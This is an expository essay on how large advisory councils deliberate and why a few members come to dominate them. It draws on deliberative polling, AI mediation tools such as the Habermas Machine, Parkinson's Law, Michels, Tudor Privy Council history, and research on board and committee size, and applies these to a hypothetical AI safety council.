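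The same arrangement can be used in a very large meeting. *Using deliberative techniques to engage the community in policy development* (Gregory, Hartz-Karp and Watson, 2008) describes a planning event in Western Australia where about 1,100 people sat at tables of ten or fewer, each with a trained facilitator. A scribe at every table typed the main points into a networked computer. A "theme team" in a back room picked out the common themes and projected them for everyone to see, which prompted further discussion at the tables.

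Organisers in Western Australia at first reserved places for stakeholders, but on controversial subjects the lobby groups they invited often tried to dominate. They then moved toward choosing participants entirely at random and gave the lobby groups other roles, such as expert witnesses and observers. A council made up of companies, unions and campaigners can't do this without changing its membership, so its small tables may be less open-minded than those of a citizens' assembly.

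The measured effects of these methods are mostly changes in the people who take part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that participants learn more facts about the policy, move toward more moderate positions and feel less hostile toward political opponents. Some of the reduction in hostility lasts. The effects also seem to hold when the format changes. A randomised trial in Nepal compared in-person meetings with an audio-only version of the Stanford platform, and Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions mostly shifted in similar ways, as they had in Finland.

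People who know more about a policy can probably give better advice on it, but a change of opinion does not prove that the new opinion is better. Influence on policy is even harder to measure. Gregory and colleagues report that the minister in Western Australia fully adopted the recommendations in many cases. But she had started all the processes herself, and one of the study's three authors was the consultant she had hired to run them.

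### Whether 100 people can speak for a nation

Eyal (2026), in *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, objects that assemblies are far too small to show what a population would think. A survey of two people could match the United States fairly well on sex, race and party and would still be worthless. Ireland's assembly of 100 and France's climate convention of 150 have the same problem to a lesser degree. If half of a country holds some view, between 40% and 60% of a random sample of 100 will usually hold it. For a sample of 150, the range is still 42% to 58%. An assembly that split 55 to 45 would therefore tell the government very little about what most of the population would think.

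Matching a group to the population on age, sex and region does not ensure that it represents people's views, because those views often depend on combinations of traits. Suburban mothers may disagree with suburban people in general and with mothers in general, and a group of 100 has room for only a few of them. Bringing in thousands of people would help, but it would be very expensive. France's convention cost more than €6 million.

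Defenders of assemblies reply that parliaments are not perfect samples either. Eyal answers that voters choose members of parliament and can remove them, but can't remove people chosen by lottery. That is a good argument against letting an assembly make policy, but it has less force against an assembly that only gives advice, since an elected government still decides. Eyal also grants that a small sample is adequate for finding out whether anyone holds a particular view, or how opinions change after discussion.

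An expert council is not a random sample, so it has an even weaker claim to report what a nation or the world thinks. The better reason to appoint forty experts is that they know different things and will raise different objections. That reason holds despite Eyal's criticism, provided the council's procedures bring those objections out.

### Letting AI draft the group's statement

Members of a group can also write down their opinions separately and have software look for common ground. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a well-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to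 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements (32, for example). A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then counts the predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election.

In the original trials, members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to prepare new versions for a second vote. A full round on one question took about 15 minutes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56%. The AI also took seconds, compared with minutes for the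 human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

The system also treated minority opinions reasonably well. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, and after the round of criticism it gave minority opinions more than their share. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, which suggests that a council could not get the same result by asking an ordinary chatbot to summarise its members' comments.

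Tests of AI summaries support that caution. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which 1,000 Americans per question gave their opinions and said whether they thought most people would disagree with them. The researchers then scored how well AI summaries represented those who saw themselves as a minority and those who did not. Enríquez and colleagues reviewed research on such summaries and report that the summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and can change with the order in which opinions are entered. This is a serious fault for a safety council, because the first member to notice a danger starts out in the minority.

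Recent trials of more modest tools have been encouraging. In a 2025 experiment that Enríquez and colleagues describe, an AI asked people to explain the reasons for their opinions without giving them new information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt no less in control of what they thought. In another experiment, showing people accurate charts of what others believed increased agreement across party lines. Council members could use either tool before a meeting without letting software write their conclusions. The reviewers stress, though, that these successes come from carefully designed settings and do not show that the tools work reliably elsewhere.

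Critics also object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's 2025 argument that a system built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation, in which people should be free to reason their way to any conclusion, including disagreement. Language models have improved greatly since the 2024 trials and would probably write better drafts now, but better drafts would not answer this objection. A statement that all forty members can accept might still leave out a dispute that their principal needs to hear about.

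Members also have to be able to check the result. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a summary of 15,000 comments on health care that reports broad agreement on building more facilities, when the comments are actually split between supporters of rural clinics and supporters of urban hospitals. Neither participants nor organisers could easily spot the mistake. He recommends showing people how the system classified their comments and letting them flag errors. This would be far easier for a council of forty than for a government with thousands of comments, since each member could check one paragraph.

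That checking takes time, however. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Members are therefore still tempted to leave the reading to others, even though AI mediation means they no longer have to wait their turn to speak.

### Who sets the question and writes the text

None of these methods lets a group control its own agenda or the text published in its name. Condorcet's voters choose between two answers that someone else has framed. In Buenos Aires the researchers chose the questions, and in a deliberative poll the organisers prepare the briefing material. Someone must set the question before the Habermas Machine can be used, and its designers decide how to count the predicted rankings. That decision involves a political choice because, as Tessler and colleagues note,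 a different counting rule could be used to give minorities more influence.

Organisers can share some of this control. The Tasmanian participants influenced their own agenda and treated the security and storage of samples as a separate subject, although the researchers had expected it to come up under governance and privacy. In Western Australia, community representatives sat on the steering committees that prepared each event, but the minister decided which problems went to the public and what to do with the answers.

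A council of forty that divides into five tables of eight will produce five sets of conclusions. If three tables want a licence for the most powerful AI models and two do not, their conclusions cannot be averaged, and somebody has to write a motion before the members can vote. A motion to "require a licence" may fail by a few votes where a motion to "consider licensing" would pass easily. The person who chooses the wording may be the chair, the rapporteur or an official who belongs to none of the tables.

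## Why do a few people come to decide for a large council?

Whoever words a motion has some power over the result, and in a large council the same few people tend to keep that power. The best-known explanation is a satire, *Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1957), which traces the growth of cabinets from five members to forty and suggests that other committees follow the same pattern. Parkinson, a historian, drew his evidence mainly from England, where small inner councils have repeatedly taken over the work of larger ones.

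### Parkinson's account

A cabinet ideally starts with five members, who are easy to assemble and can act quickly and in secret. Four of them know finance, foreign policy, defence and law respectively, and the prime minister is usually the fifth, who has mastered none of these subjects.

The cabinet soon grows to seven or nine members, supposedly because it needs more expertise. Parkinson says that in a cabinet of nine, three members make policy, two supply information, one warns about money, one chairs, and two say nothing.

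The next members join mainly because they would cause trouble if left out. A seat makes them share the blame for every decision, which silences their opposition. As the membership rises from ten toward twenty, finding a date when everyone is free becomes hard. The newcomers report back to the outside groups they represent, so the cabinet can no longer keep secrets. They also begin to prepare speeches, and afterwards give their friends inaccurate accounts of what they said. As they assert themselves more, other groups demand seats more loudly.

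Once a cabinet has a little over twenty members, the five who matter start meeting beforehand. The full meeting then has little left to decide, and its members stop resisting newcomers because the meeting is already a waste of time, however many people attend. The cabinet grows to thirty or forty. Outside groups may take decades to notice how little their seats are worth, and by then another body is doing the cabinet's work.

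Parkinson credits these findings to an "Institute of Comitology". He also offers a formula, the coefficient of inefficiency, for the size at which a committee stops working. Its inputs include the chairman's patience and the blood pressure of the three oldest members. The formula isn't a real measurement, but Parkinson is making a serious observation about incentives. While a council makes the decisions, its members have a reason to keep it small, because each new member takes some of their time and influence. Once a few people make the decisions elsewhere, that reason disappears, and whoever appoints the members can hand out seats to please people.

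### Parkinson's figures and the historians

Parkinson claimed that this cycle had run five times in England, and that each new council started as a small group inside an older one. He began with the council of nobles that became the House of Lords. His figures for its successors follow.

| Body | Members, according to Parkinson |
|---|---|
| King's Council | Fewer than 10 in about 1257; 11 in 1378; 20 in 1433; 41 in 1504; 172 before it ceased to meet |
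| Privy Council | 9 at first; 20 in 1540; 29 in 1547; 44 in 1558; 47 in 1679; 67 in 1723; 200 in 1902; 300 in 1951 |
| Cabinet Council | 8 at first; 12 by about 1700; 20 by 1725 |
| Cabinet | 5 in 1740; 12 in 1801; 16 in 1885; 20 in 1900; 23 in 1939; 18 in 1954 |

Some of these numbers are well supported. According to Gale's *The Tudor Privy Council, c. 1540–1603*, the Privy Council had 19 members in August 1540, and later reached 32 under Edward VI and more than 50 under Mary I. But Elizabeth I, who succeeded Mary in November 1558, had only 18 councillors by the end of that year and never more than 20 afterwards. In July 1596 she had nine. Parkinson mentions attempts to save the Privy Council in her reign, but his figures jump from 44 in 1558 to 47 in 1679, which leaves out the more than four decades when her council was small.

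The earlier figures depend on whom one counts. Henry VII appointed at least 227 councillors in 24 years, but they probably never all met together, and attendance at meetings in Star Chamber, a room at Westminster, averaged 15. Historians also disagree about when the Privy Council began. Watts explains in *Counsel and the King's Council in England, c.1340-c.1540* that Geoffrey Elton argued that it was a new institution of the 1530s, whereas most historians think it evolved gradually from the medieval King's Council. If Elton was right, the Privy Council started with 15 to 19 members, about twice Parkinson's figure of nine.

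Copies and summaries of Parkinson's essay differ on when the Cabinet Council took over from the Privy Council. One full copy has "about 1615", which is much too early. Blauvelt (1902), in *The Development of Cabinet Government in England*, traced the first account of an English cabinet council to events of 1640 and thought that the arrangement became permanent in 1660. Carter (1958), in *The administrative work of the English Privy Council 1679-1714*, found that the Privy Council still met often after that and handled a very large amount of business. The Cabinet made the decisions and the Privy Council carried them out, until the Cabinet and the government departments gradually took over that work as well. According to Our American Revolution's *The Privy Council and Cabinet*, the Privy Council lost much of its authority only over the course of the eighteenth century.

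The Privy Council is an imperfect model for an advisory council on AI, because it governed as well as advised. Its members could issue orders on their own signatures, without the monarch's explicit approval. A purely advisory body has no administrative work of this kind to continue with if the people it advises start ignoring it.

### Michels and the power of officials

Parkinson blamed growing membership, but the sociologist Robert Michels had argued in 1911 that organisation itself puts a few people in charge. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members. He belonged to it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

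Michels begins his argument, reprinted in part in Michels (1970), *Oligarchy*, by claiming that ten thousand people cannot settle their business by discussing it together, so they choose delegates. At first they keep these delegates under tight control. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, a league's chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and its representative needed a written authority signed by every member to negotiate with employers. Many early English trade unions chose their delegates in rotation or by lot.

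Then the work becomes harder, and a delegate has to understand the law, write good letters and speak well, so the members can no longer send just anyone. The German party opened a school for its officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended and 40 went back to manual labour. He thought such schools unintentionally widened the gap between leaders and members.

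Officials also have an advantage because they are always there. They deal with important business as it comes in, get used to deciding it without asking anyone, and in time acquire what Michels calls a moral right to their posts. They also control information. Ordinary members receive summary reports, which are a poor basis for supervising the people who write them. Even at party congresses, delegates increasingly sent the important questions to committees that met in private. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* quotes Michels's conclusion, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", where oligarchy means rule by a few.

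The main objection to Michels is that he treated a tendency as a law. Jacobin's critical article grants that there is "at least a tendency" for professional officials to dominate large parties. Michels used the word "tendency" himself, but he also called the result inevitable, which his evidence, drawn mostly from socialist parties and trade unions, cannot establish. If organisation alone were enough to put a few people in control, the rules members adopted would hardly matter.

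The first step of his argument does not apply to a council of forty, because its members can all sit in one room. They may also know more about AI than the staff do. But they have other jobs, while the secretariat works on council business every day, so his points about continuous presence and summary reports apply almost unchanged.

### What happens between meetings

A council that meets four times a year cannot answer a minister's letter that needs a reply by Friday. The chair answers it, and the other members hear about it at the next meeting, when they will be reluctant to contradict the reply. This kind of urgency also gave Charles I's inner committee more influence. According to Blauvelt, in about 1640 the committee met whenever the secretaries of state received unusual news, while the full Privy Council met only at set days and hours unless the King specially summoned it.

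Small groups are also better at keeping secrets. If each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance that somebody leaks it is about 10% in a group of five and 55% in a group of forty. When Charles II dismissed his Privy Council in 1679, he told its members that their great numbers had made it unfit for "the secrecy and despatch of business" and had forced him to consult a smaller committee. An AI company with unreleased test results has the same reason to show them to two or three council members instead of all forty. The other members then have to debate the danger without the evidence their colleagues have seen.

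The person who drafts a text has a different advantage. Suppose a rapporteur's first draft recommends that companies test their models voluntarily. A member who wants compulsory testing must then use some of the plenary's scarce time to persuade the council to change the text, whereas the rapporteur needed no one's permission to write it. Members can argue over three or four sentences in an afternoon, so most of the others will stay in unchallenged.

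Whoever controls the agenda decides the order of the questions and how much time each one gets. A few members can also discuss an item before the rest see it. In 1662 Charles II's inner committee met at the house of his chief minister, the Earl of Clarendon, to consider selling Dunkirk, then an English-held port. Everyone present agreed to the sale, but the King put off his decision until he had consulted the Privy Council. According to Blauvelt, the Council held a long debate in which the committee's members repeated their case that the port was useless, and only one man opposed the sale. The Council did deliberate, but the committee had already chosen the proposal and practised the arguments for it. It is impossible to tell whether the other councillors were convinced or just saw which way the King was leaning.

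Outsiders prefer to deal with one person, who soon knows things the members don't. Under Elizabeth I, most letters from abroad went to her principal secretary, who also acted as the Privy Council's chairman. He chose which letters to show the Queen and usually drafted her formal letters on foreign policy. Gale's essay calls it extremely unclear how much the Council as a whole contributed to those drafts. A modern secretariat can end up in a similar position without anyone planning it. For example, a minister's adviser might call to ask what the council thinks about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even if the council hasn't discussed them, the official who takes the call might give a sensible answer, which the adviser then records as the council's view.

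Each of these advantages tends to lead to another. The person who answered the urgent letter has the file, and so is the obvious choice to draft the report. Informal habits can also turn into institutions. Blauvelt cites a contemporary of Clarendon who said that the inner committee's meetings began as something like private conversations and later became formal councils.

A few people can come to decide for a small council too. A council of eight that meets four times a year still needs someone to answer its letters between meetings. Elizabeth I's Privy Council never had more than 20 members after her first weeks as queen, yet in 1578 one of them, the Earl of Leicester, described their discussions of affairs with her as "both seldom and slender". Instead, she took advice from individual councillors, from diplomats and perhaps from women of her household. Extra members make secrecy, scheduling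 and joint drafting harder, so they probably speed up a process that would have begun anyway.

### Committees on company boards

The data on company boards are better than those on Tudor councils. *Death by committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021) measured the share of directors' meetings at United States companies that were held by committees made up entirely of outside directors, who are not company executives. That share rose from 25% in 1996 to 45% in 2010.

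An earlier version of the paper, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2016), drew on more than 30,000 observations, each covering one company in one year. The average size of boards and their average number of committees remained stable, but committee meetings nearly doubled, from about 11 a year to about 20, around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed the Act after a series of accounting scandals. Together with new stock exchange rules, it gave auditing, executive pay and the nomination of directors to committees of independent directors.

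Work can therefore move into committees even when membership does not grow. The timing also counts against a strict reading of Michels, because the shift followed a change in the rules, not simply the existence of an organisation. But the rules may have worked partly by changing habits, since committee activity rose nearly as much at companies whose boards already had the required structure.

Adams and colleagues argue that the change made boards less well informed. An executive who sits on a committee as a full member has reason to share what he knows. If he attends only by invitation, he has no formal say and may best influence the result by withholding or slanting information. The share-trading data fit this idea. When boards did more of their work in outsider-only committees, outside directors who bought shares in their own company made worse investments, which suggests that they knew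 less about the company.

Companies also did somewhat worse when committees held a larger share of meetings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (a typical difference between boards) was associated with a 0.72% weaker stock-market reaction to acquisition announcements. An increase as large as the one around 2002 was associated with a fall of about 2.5% in Tobin's *q*, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. When the researchers measured the committees' stated responsibilities instead of their meetings, the fall was only 0.45%.

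A count of meetings does not show who made the decisions. Committees make recommendations and the full board keeps collective responsibility, as UNSW BusinessThink's *Do board committees hinder decision-making?* points out, so a board may still overrule its committees. Companies in difficulty might also hold more committee meetings, which would make the committees look harmful. Adams and colleagues used statistical methods to allow for this, but still advise caution about drawing policy conclusions. The study's evidence about information is probably the most useful part for an AI council. If a working group on model testing has no engineers from the companies that build the models, those engineers may tell it less than they would tell the full council.

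### Whether growth causes the loss of power

Parkinson argues that growth leads a council's important members to meet separately, and that the council's loss of real business then allows it to grow further. These two claims lead to different predictions.

If growth causes a council to lose influence, membership should rise while the council is still influential. Complaints about its size should follow, an inner group should form later, and cutting the membership should help restore the council's influence. If losing influence is what allows a council to grow, the inner group should form before the growth, the new seats should be mostly honorary, and cutting the membership should change little.

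The second explanation accounts for the largest numbers. Parkinson counted 67 privy counsellors in 1723 and 300 in 1951, and the BBC's guide *Privy Council*, written some decades later, gives a figure of about 600. Nearly all of this growth came after the Cabinet had taken over, so it cannot have caused the loss of power. Membership had become largely an honour. Appointment is for life, there is no fixed number of members and everyone in the Cabinet joins, according to the Privy Council Office's *Can I complain to the Privy Council about a Chartered Body?*. The Institute for Government explains that the leader of the opposition is appointed in recognition of seniority. The council now has nine scheduled meetings a year and, according to the Privy Council Office, a staff of six.

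Honorary seats are much older than the Cabinet. Blauvelt reports that Henry VIII appointed some councillors on the clear understanding that he would rarely, if ever, consult them. His father, Henry VII, had entrusted his most important business to only two men.

Mary's reign fits the first explanation better, because her Council grew while it was still governing the country, and a smaller working group followed. Within a few days of seizing the throne in July 1553, Mary chose 18 councillors, almost none of whom had held high office. By early September she had added 22 more, including 17 former privy councillors, who soon became the most active members. Membership eventually passed 50, but only 19 people regularly did the work, and people persistently complained that the Council was too large and unwieldy.

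Two monarchs tried having a smaller council. The journal of the House of Commons records that in April 1679 Charles II set up a new Privy Council, which was never to exceed thirty members, and promised to take its advice in all important affairs. (Parkinson's figure of 47 for that year must refer to the old Council.) The plan came from Sir William Temple, a diplomat. According to Blauvelt, an inner group of nine soon formed, and then a group of three. Members stopped attending, and the King abandoned the plan.

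Thirty is still a large group, so size may still have been the problem. The historian Macaulay thought the number alone was a very serious objection. In his essay on Temple, in *Critical and Historical Essays*, he recalled that one experienced statesman had found even a cabinet of thirteen inconveniently large. Parkinson would have expected the inner groups to form in a council of thirty.

Elizabeth's cut to the Council in 1558 worked better. She left most domestic government to the smaller Council, though she kept much of foreign policy for herself. But she had 18 councillors, almost as many as the 19 who had done the regular work under Mary, so the cut may mainly have removed people who had been doing little. Neither case isolates the effect of size, because each monarch also changed who the councillors were.

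A third possibility is that the leader a council advises causes both its growth and its loss of influence. Charles II blamed the Council's size for his use of a smaller committee, but he had greatly increased its numbers himself. Blauvelt thinks the king probably did this to make the Council harder to call together. When the person who controls a council's size complains about it, the complaint is weak evidence that size caused the loss of influence.

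The principal's position also matters. Watts describes a long-standing view that medieval councils were strongest when the king was weak, absent or a child, because he then needed their help or could not refuse it, and that energetic kings could do without an organised council. Watts adds that this explanation works less well from the 1480s, when even forceful monarchs ruled with organised councils.

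The English record therefore shows that councils often grow after they lose influence. It also gives some reason to think that growth can weaken them, but it cannot show how much of the damage comes from size alone. Modern AI councils tend to start large. The European Commission named all 52 members of its expert group at once, so an earlier loss of influence doesn't explain the group's size. But a principal that never intended to rely on its advisers could still choose a large council from the start, because that satisfies the most people. The council's size would then be some evidence of the principal's intentions, even if it didn't harm the discussion.

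### When delegation helps the full council

Passing work to a few people is often sensible. A council that meets four times a year for two hours has eight hours of discussion a year. If it also forms five groups of eight, each meeting for two hours a month, it gains 120 hours a year in groups small enough for members to answer one another. The full council can then spend its eight hours on the points that the groups could not settle.

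Committees can also help people participate. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Build a Better Board* argues that chairing a committee helps directors from minorities contribute sooner, because they start in a small group on a subject they know and bring the confidence they gain to the full board. It also recommends temporary committees for matters too urgent or detailed for the normal pace of board meetings. A council asked to comment within a week on a serious AI accident would have little choice but to use one.

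The Tudor Privy Council may have governed better because of its inner groups, and might have achieved nothing without them. When it grew to 32 members under Edward VI, the principal secretary, William Cecil, kept it effective by running business through a small working group. Lord Paget, one of Mary's councillors, organised committees for the same purpose. The large membership kept important people attached to the government while a few did the daily work.

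Michels accepted that delegation was useful. He called organisation "the weapon of the weak" because workers had no chance against their employers without it. But he objected that the members could not take back the power they had lent. A plenary is more likely to take it back if its members see the arguments that the small group rejected and still have time to change that group's conclusion.

Economists have a more technical objection to delegation. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Li, Rosen and Suen in which two people with different aims each hold private information, so letting one of them decide alone loses what the other knows. If the group can choose its own voting rule, it does better to keep everyone in the discussion, even if only some of the votes count. A council could apply this by having five members agree on a text in front of the other 35, who could speak but not vote.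 This would preserve the information but bring back the shortage of speaking time that made delegation attractive.

Who sits in the small group also matters. In other models that Adams and colleagues review, members who disagree have more reason to gather evidence, because they hope to persuade one another. Five people who already agree may decide quickly and learn little. Elizabeth's Council had a related problem late in her reign, when she often replaced dead councillors with their sons and left ambitious outsiders no way to join. After the Earl of Essex led a rebellion in February 1601, she appointed three new councillors that June and a fourth the following year.

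## Is there a size at which a council stops working?

Parkinson put the size at which a committee fails at between 19.9 and 22.4 members, with the decimals representing people who miss part of the meeting. If he was right, a council of forty cannot work, and a principal could avoid the problem by appointing nineteen people. But the figure comes from his mock formula, which in full is:

*x* = *m* × *o* × (*a* − *d*) / (*y* + *p* × √*b*)

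In the numerator, *m* is the average attendance, *o* the number of members influenced by pressure groups, *a* the members' average age, and *d* the distance in centimetres between the two members who sit farthest apart. In the denominator, *y* is the number of years the committee has existed, *p* the chairman's patience, and *b* the blood pressure of the three oldest members. If the members are 60 on average and the table is four metres long, *a* − *d* is 60 − 400, or −340, so the formula gives a negative number of members as the size at which the committee stops working.

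Parkinson also listed the cabinets of more than 60 countries and suggested that those with more than 21 members were no longer the real power. Eight countries had cabinets that large, but seven of them were communist states, where the party leadership ruled whatever the size of the cabinet.

His more serious reason was that, with more than 20 people present, separate conversations start at either end of the table, so a member has to stand to be heard and then can't help making a speech. That is a fair description of a large meeting, but discussion already changes in much smaller groups, as the experiments with groups of five and ten showed.

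### The cabinets of 197 countries

Three physicists in Vienna, Klimek, Hanel and Thurner, later tested the idea on real governments in *To how many politicians should government be left?* (2008). They used CIA data from November 2007 to count the cabinet members of 197 countries and self-governing territories. The cabinets ranged from 5 members in Liechtenstein and Monaco to 54 in Sri Lanka. They compared cabinet size with the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and with three World Bank measures of governance.

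Countries with larger cabinets scored lower on all four. The second column below gives the published correlations, where −1 means a perfect straight-line decline and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Indicator | Published correlation with cabinet size | Rough estimate for individual countries |
|---|---|---|
| Human development | −0.88 | −0.6 |
| Political stability | −0.88 | −0.6 |
| Citizens' voice in choosing their government | −0.82 | −0.5 |
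| Government effectiveness | −0.73 | −0.4 |

The published correlations are so high partly because they are based on averages rather than individual countries. Klimek and colleagues averaged the scores of all countries with the same number of ministers, then correlated those averages with cabinet size. Canada and Somalia both had 32 ministers, so their scores were averaged together, along with those of Algeria and Cuba. Averaging removes most of the variation that cabinet size cannot explain, and it reduces 197 countries to 34 data points, one for each size. Sri Lanka, then in a civil war, was the only country with its cabinet size, so it counts as much as all fifteen countries with 19 ministers combined.

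The last column of the table is a rough attempt to undo the averaging. It uses the number of countries at each cabinet size and assumes that scores decline in a straight line as size increases and vary equally at every size. On these assumptions, cabinet size would account for roughly 15% to 35% of the differences in scores between countries, whereas the published correlations imply 53% to 77%.

Klimek and colleagues also report that the line they fitted to each indicator crosses the world average at a cabinet size of 18 to 20. This is weak evidence for Parkinson's limit, because the average cabinet on their list had about 20 members, and a straight line fitted to data of this kind will cross the average score at roughly the average size, whether or not anything changes there. If the average had been 30 members, the same method would probably have put the limit near 30.

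The remaining correlation does not show that large cabinets cause bad government. A president who ends a civil war by giving every armed faction a ministry will have a large cabinet and an unstable country, but the war caused both. Klimek and colleagues note that some ethnically mixed countries have a minister for each group. They also suggest that cabinets grow where a ruler holds all the power, because a seat then matters less. They checked whether cabinet size merely reflected a country's area or population and found no significant correlation with either, but with only 34 data points they could easily have missed one.

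Some countries with large cabinets are exceptions. Australia and New Zealand each had 27 cabinet members and Canada had 32, yet all three had high governance scores (Johnston 2008, *Physicists quantify the 'coefficient of inefficiency'*).

Even in stable democracies, politics helps determine the size of a cabinet. Indridason's *A number of factors determine Cabinet size* describes a study of 17 West European countries between 1944 and 2005, in which each extra party in a coalition added about one minister. Two equal parties cannot divide three ministries fairly, so the easiest solution is to create a fourth. Indridason also cites research linking larger cabinets to higher spending and deficits. The usual explanation is that each minister gains from spending on his own department, while the whole cabinet shares the blame for the cost. That would be an effect of size, but it doesn't require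 discussion to break down at any particular number.

### Where the number 20 comes from in the model

Klimek and colleagues also built a computer model to explain why 20 might be special. Each member starts either for or against a proposal. The members form a ring, and each is linked to the eight nearest members, or to everyone if the group has nine members or fewer. The program then replaces about a tenth of the links with random ones, because ministers also talk to people outside their faction.

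The program goes through the members one at a time, in random order. A member changes sides if more than 60% of the colleagues linked to that member disagree, which means at least five out of eight. This continues until nobody changes sides any more. The researchers then record whether the whole group agrees, and they summarise the results in a measure called *dissensus*:

*D*(*N*) = ⟨Θ(1 − max(*A*, *N* − *A*)/*N*)⟩

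*A* is the number of members who end up against the proposal, so the fraction is the share of the group in the larger camp. If everyone agrees, that share is 1, the expression in brackets is 0, and Θ is 0. If anyone disagrees, Θ is 1. The angle brackets mean an average over many runs, with every possible starting division equally likely. A *D*(*N*) of 0.2 therefore means one run in five ends without full agreement.

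Groups of fewer than ten always agree, except for groups of eight. If eight members start divided four against four, each faces four opponents among seven colleagues. That is 57%, short of the 60% needed to change a member's mind. This is one of nine possible starting divisions, so *D*(8) is 1/9. The researchers chose the 60% rule mainly to produce this result, as a reference to Parkinson's observation that no country had a cabinet of eight.

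From 10 to 18 members, *D*(*N*) rises by about 0.013 with each new member. Beyond about 20, it rises by only 0.0065 per member. Going from 10 members to 18 therefore adds about ten percentage points to the share of groups that fail to agree, and going from 20 to 35 adds about the same. Larger groups continue to do worse, but there is no sudden collapse at 20. Klimek and colleagues infer that members of a group with more than about 20 members have less reason to resist newcomers, so the group grows more easily.

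The position of the break depends on the eight links. Five neighbours who agree can hold out against everybody else, because each has four allies among eight links and so faces at most four opponents. The break comes when the group has room for four such blocks, and four blocks of five make 20 members. With six links, a block needs only four people, which would put the break at about 16. With twelve links, it needs six people, and the break would come at about 24. (These figures ignore the random links.)

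When the researchers ran the model with six links, the break moved and disagreement became more common, as *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008) also shows. The researchers give no evidence that real ministers listen to eight colleagues. The model therefore shows how factions could make agreement harder as a group grows, but it does not establish 20 as a general limit for councils.

In the model, agreement also counts as success. Its members only count their opponents, without hearing any reasons. In a group of nine, the smaller side always gives way, even if it is right.

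### Companies with larger boards

Company boards provide better evidence, because there are thousands of them and researchers can measure how well their companies do. Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, studied 452 large American industrial companies using data from 1984 to 1991. Those with smaller boards had higher market values, as measured by Tobin's *q*, even after he allowed for company size, industry and growth opportunities.

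Yermack's figures don't support a limit of 20 either. *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (1994), an earlier version of the study, covered 792 companies. Company value was lower with each increase in board size from four directors to ten, then levelled off. If growth makes boards less effective, these data suggest that most of the loss occurs by the time they have ten directors.

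But poor results may also lead a company to enlarge its board, for instance by bringing in directors to help with a crisis. Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, examined 6,000 companies between 1991 and 2003. A simple comparison again favoured small boards. When they accounted for each company's past performance, the estimated effect of board size shrank by more than 90% and was no longer statistically significant. A fuller analysis found no effect. They caution that their method relies on each company's own history and may miss some kinds of error, and that a natural experiment would be better.

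Since 1976, German law has required large companies to have at least 12 members on their supervisory boards, and at least 16 once they have more than 10,000 employees in Germany. The supervisory board appoints, advises and monitors the executives, who sit on a separate board and run the company. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compared companies just below the 10,000-employee threshold with companies just above it. Most companies in both groups had exactly the minimum number of members, which suggests that many would have kept a smaller board if the law had allowed it.

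Return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns, was 2 to 3 percentage points lower just above the threshold. Tobin's *q* was about 0.20 lower, compared with an average of 1.35. When the law came in, companies with more than 10,000 employees had to enlarge their boards the most, and their return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2 percentage points relative to smaller companies.

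These samples are small, since the main comparison used 67 companies and the study of the law's introduction compared 38 companies with 38 others. Some companies might have avoided hiring a 10,001st employee to keep a smaller board, although Jenter and colleagues found no sign of this. They could not explain exactly why the larger boards did worse. Companies with larger boards had lower profit margins and made less successful acquisitions, but they did not pay executives more or replace fewer chief executives. The harm persisted, so the disruption of adding new people was not the only cause.

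The German and American results may both be right. If every company chooses the board that suits it, a comparison of companies may show no link between size and performance, even though forcing a company to add four directors would harm it. Banks, for example, may need large boards. Adams and Mehran (2005), in *Corporate Performance, Board Structure and its Determinants in the Banking Industry*, found that American banks with larger boards did no worse than others between 1959 and 1999. They suggest that frequent mergers and the structure of bank holding companies may make extra directors useful.

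The German evidence fits poorly with Parkinson's claim, because the damage appears between 12 and 16 members, where he expected committees to still work. The evidence can't show what happens at 20 members. German law requires that many for companies with more than 20,000 employees, but Jenter and colleagues found only 21 companies close enough to that threshold, too few to study.

### Committees that set interest rates

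A central bank's monetary policy committee has a narrower task than a company board. It usually sets interest rates, and inflation is a partial measure of how well it does. *Central Banking by Committee* (Sibert, 2006) reviewed research on groups and reported that people put in less effort as a group grows, unless others can identify and evaluate their contributions. It concluded that the ideal committee may not have many more than five members and that it should publish their votes. Sibert based this judgment mostly on research into other kinds of groups rather than on measurements of central banks.

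In *Too Many Cooks?*, Berger and Nitsch (2010) compared committee size with inflation at 33 central banks from 1960 to 2006. Inflation was lowest with about five members when they looked only at changes within each country, and with about nine when they also compared countries with one another. In the within-country comparison, moving from a single decision-maker to a committee of five went with inflation about two percentage points lower, and the benefit disappeared as membership approached ten.

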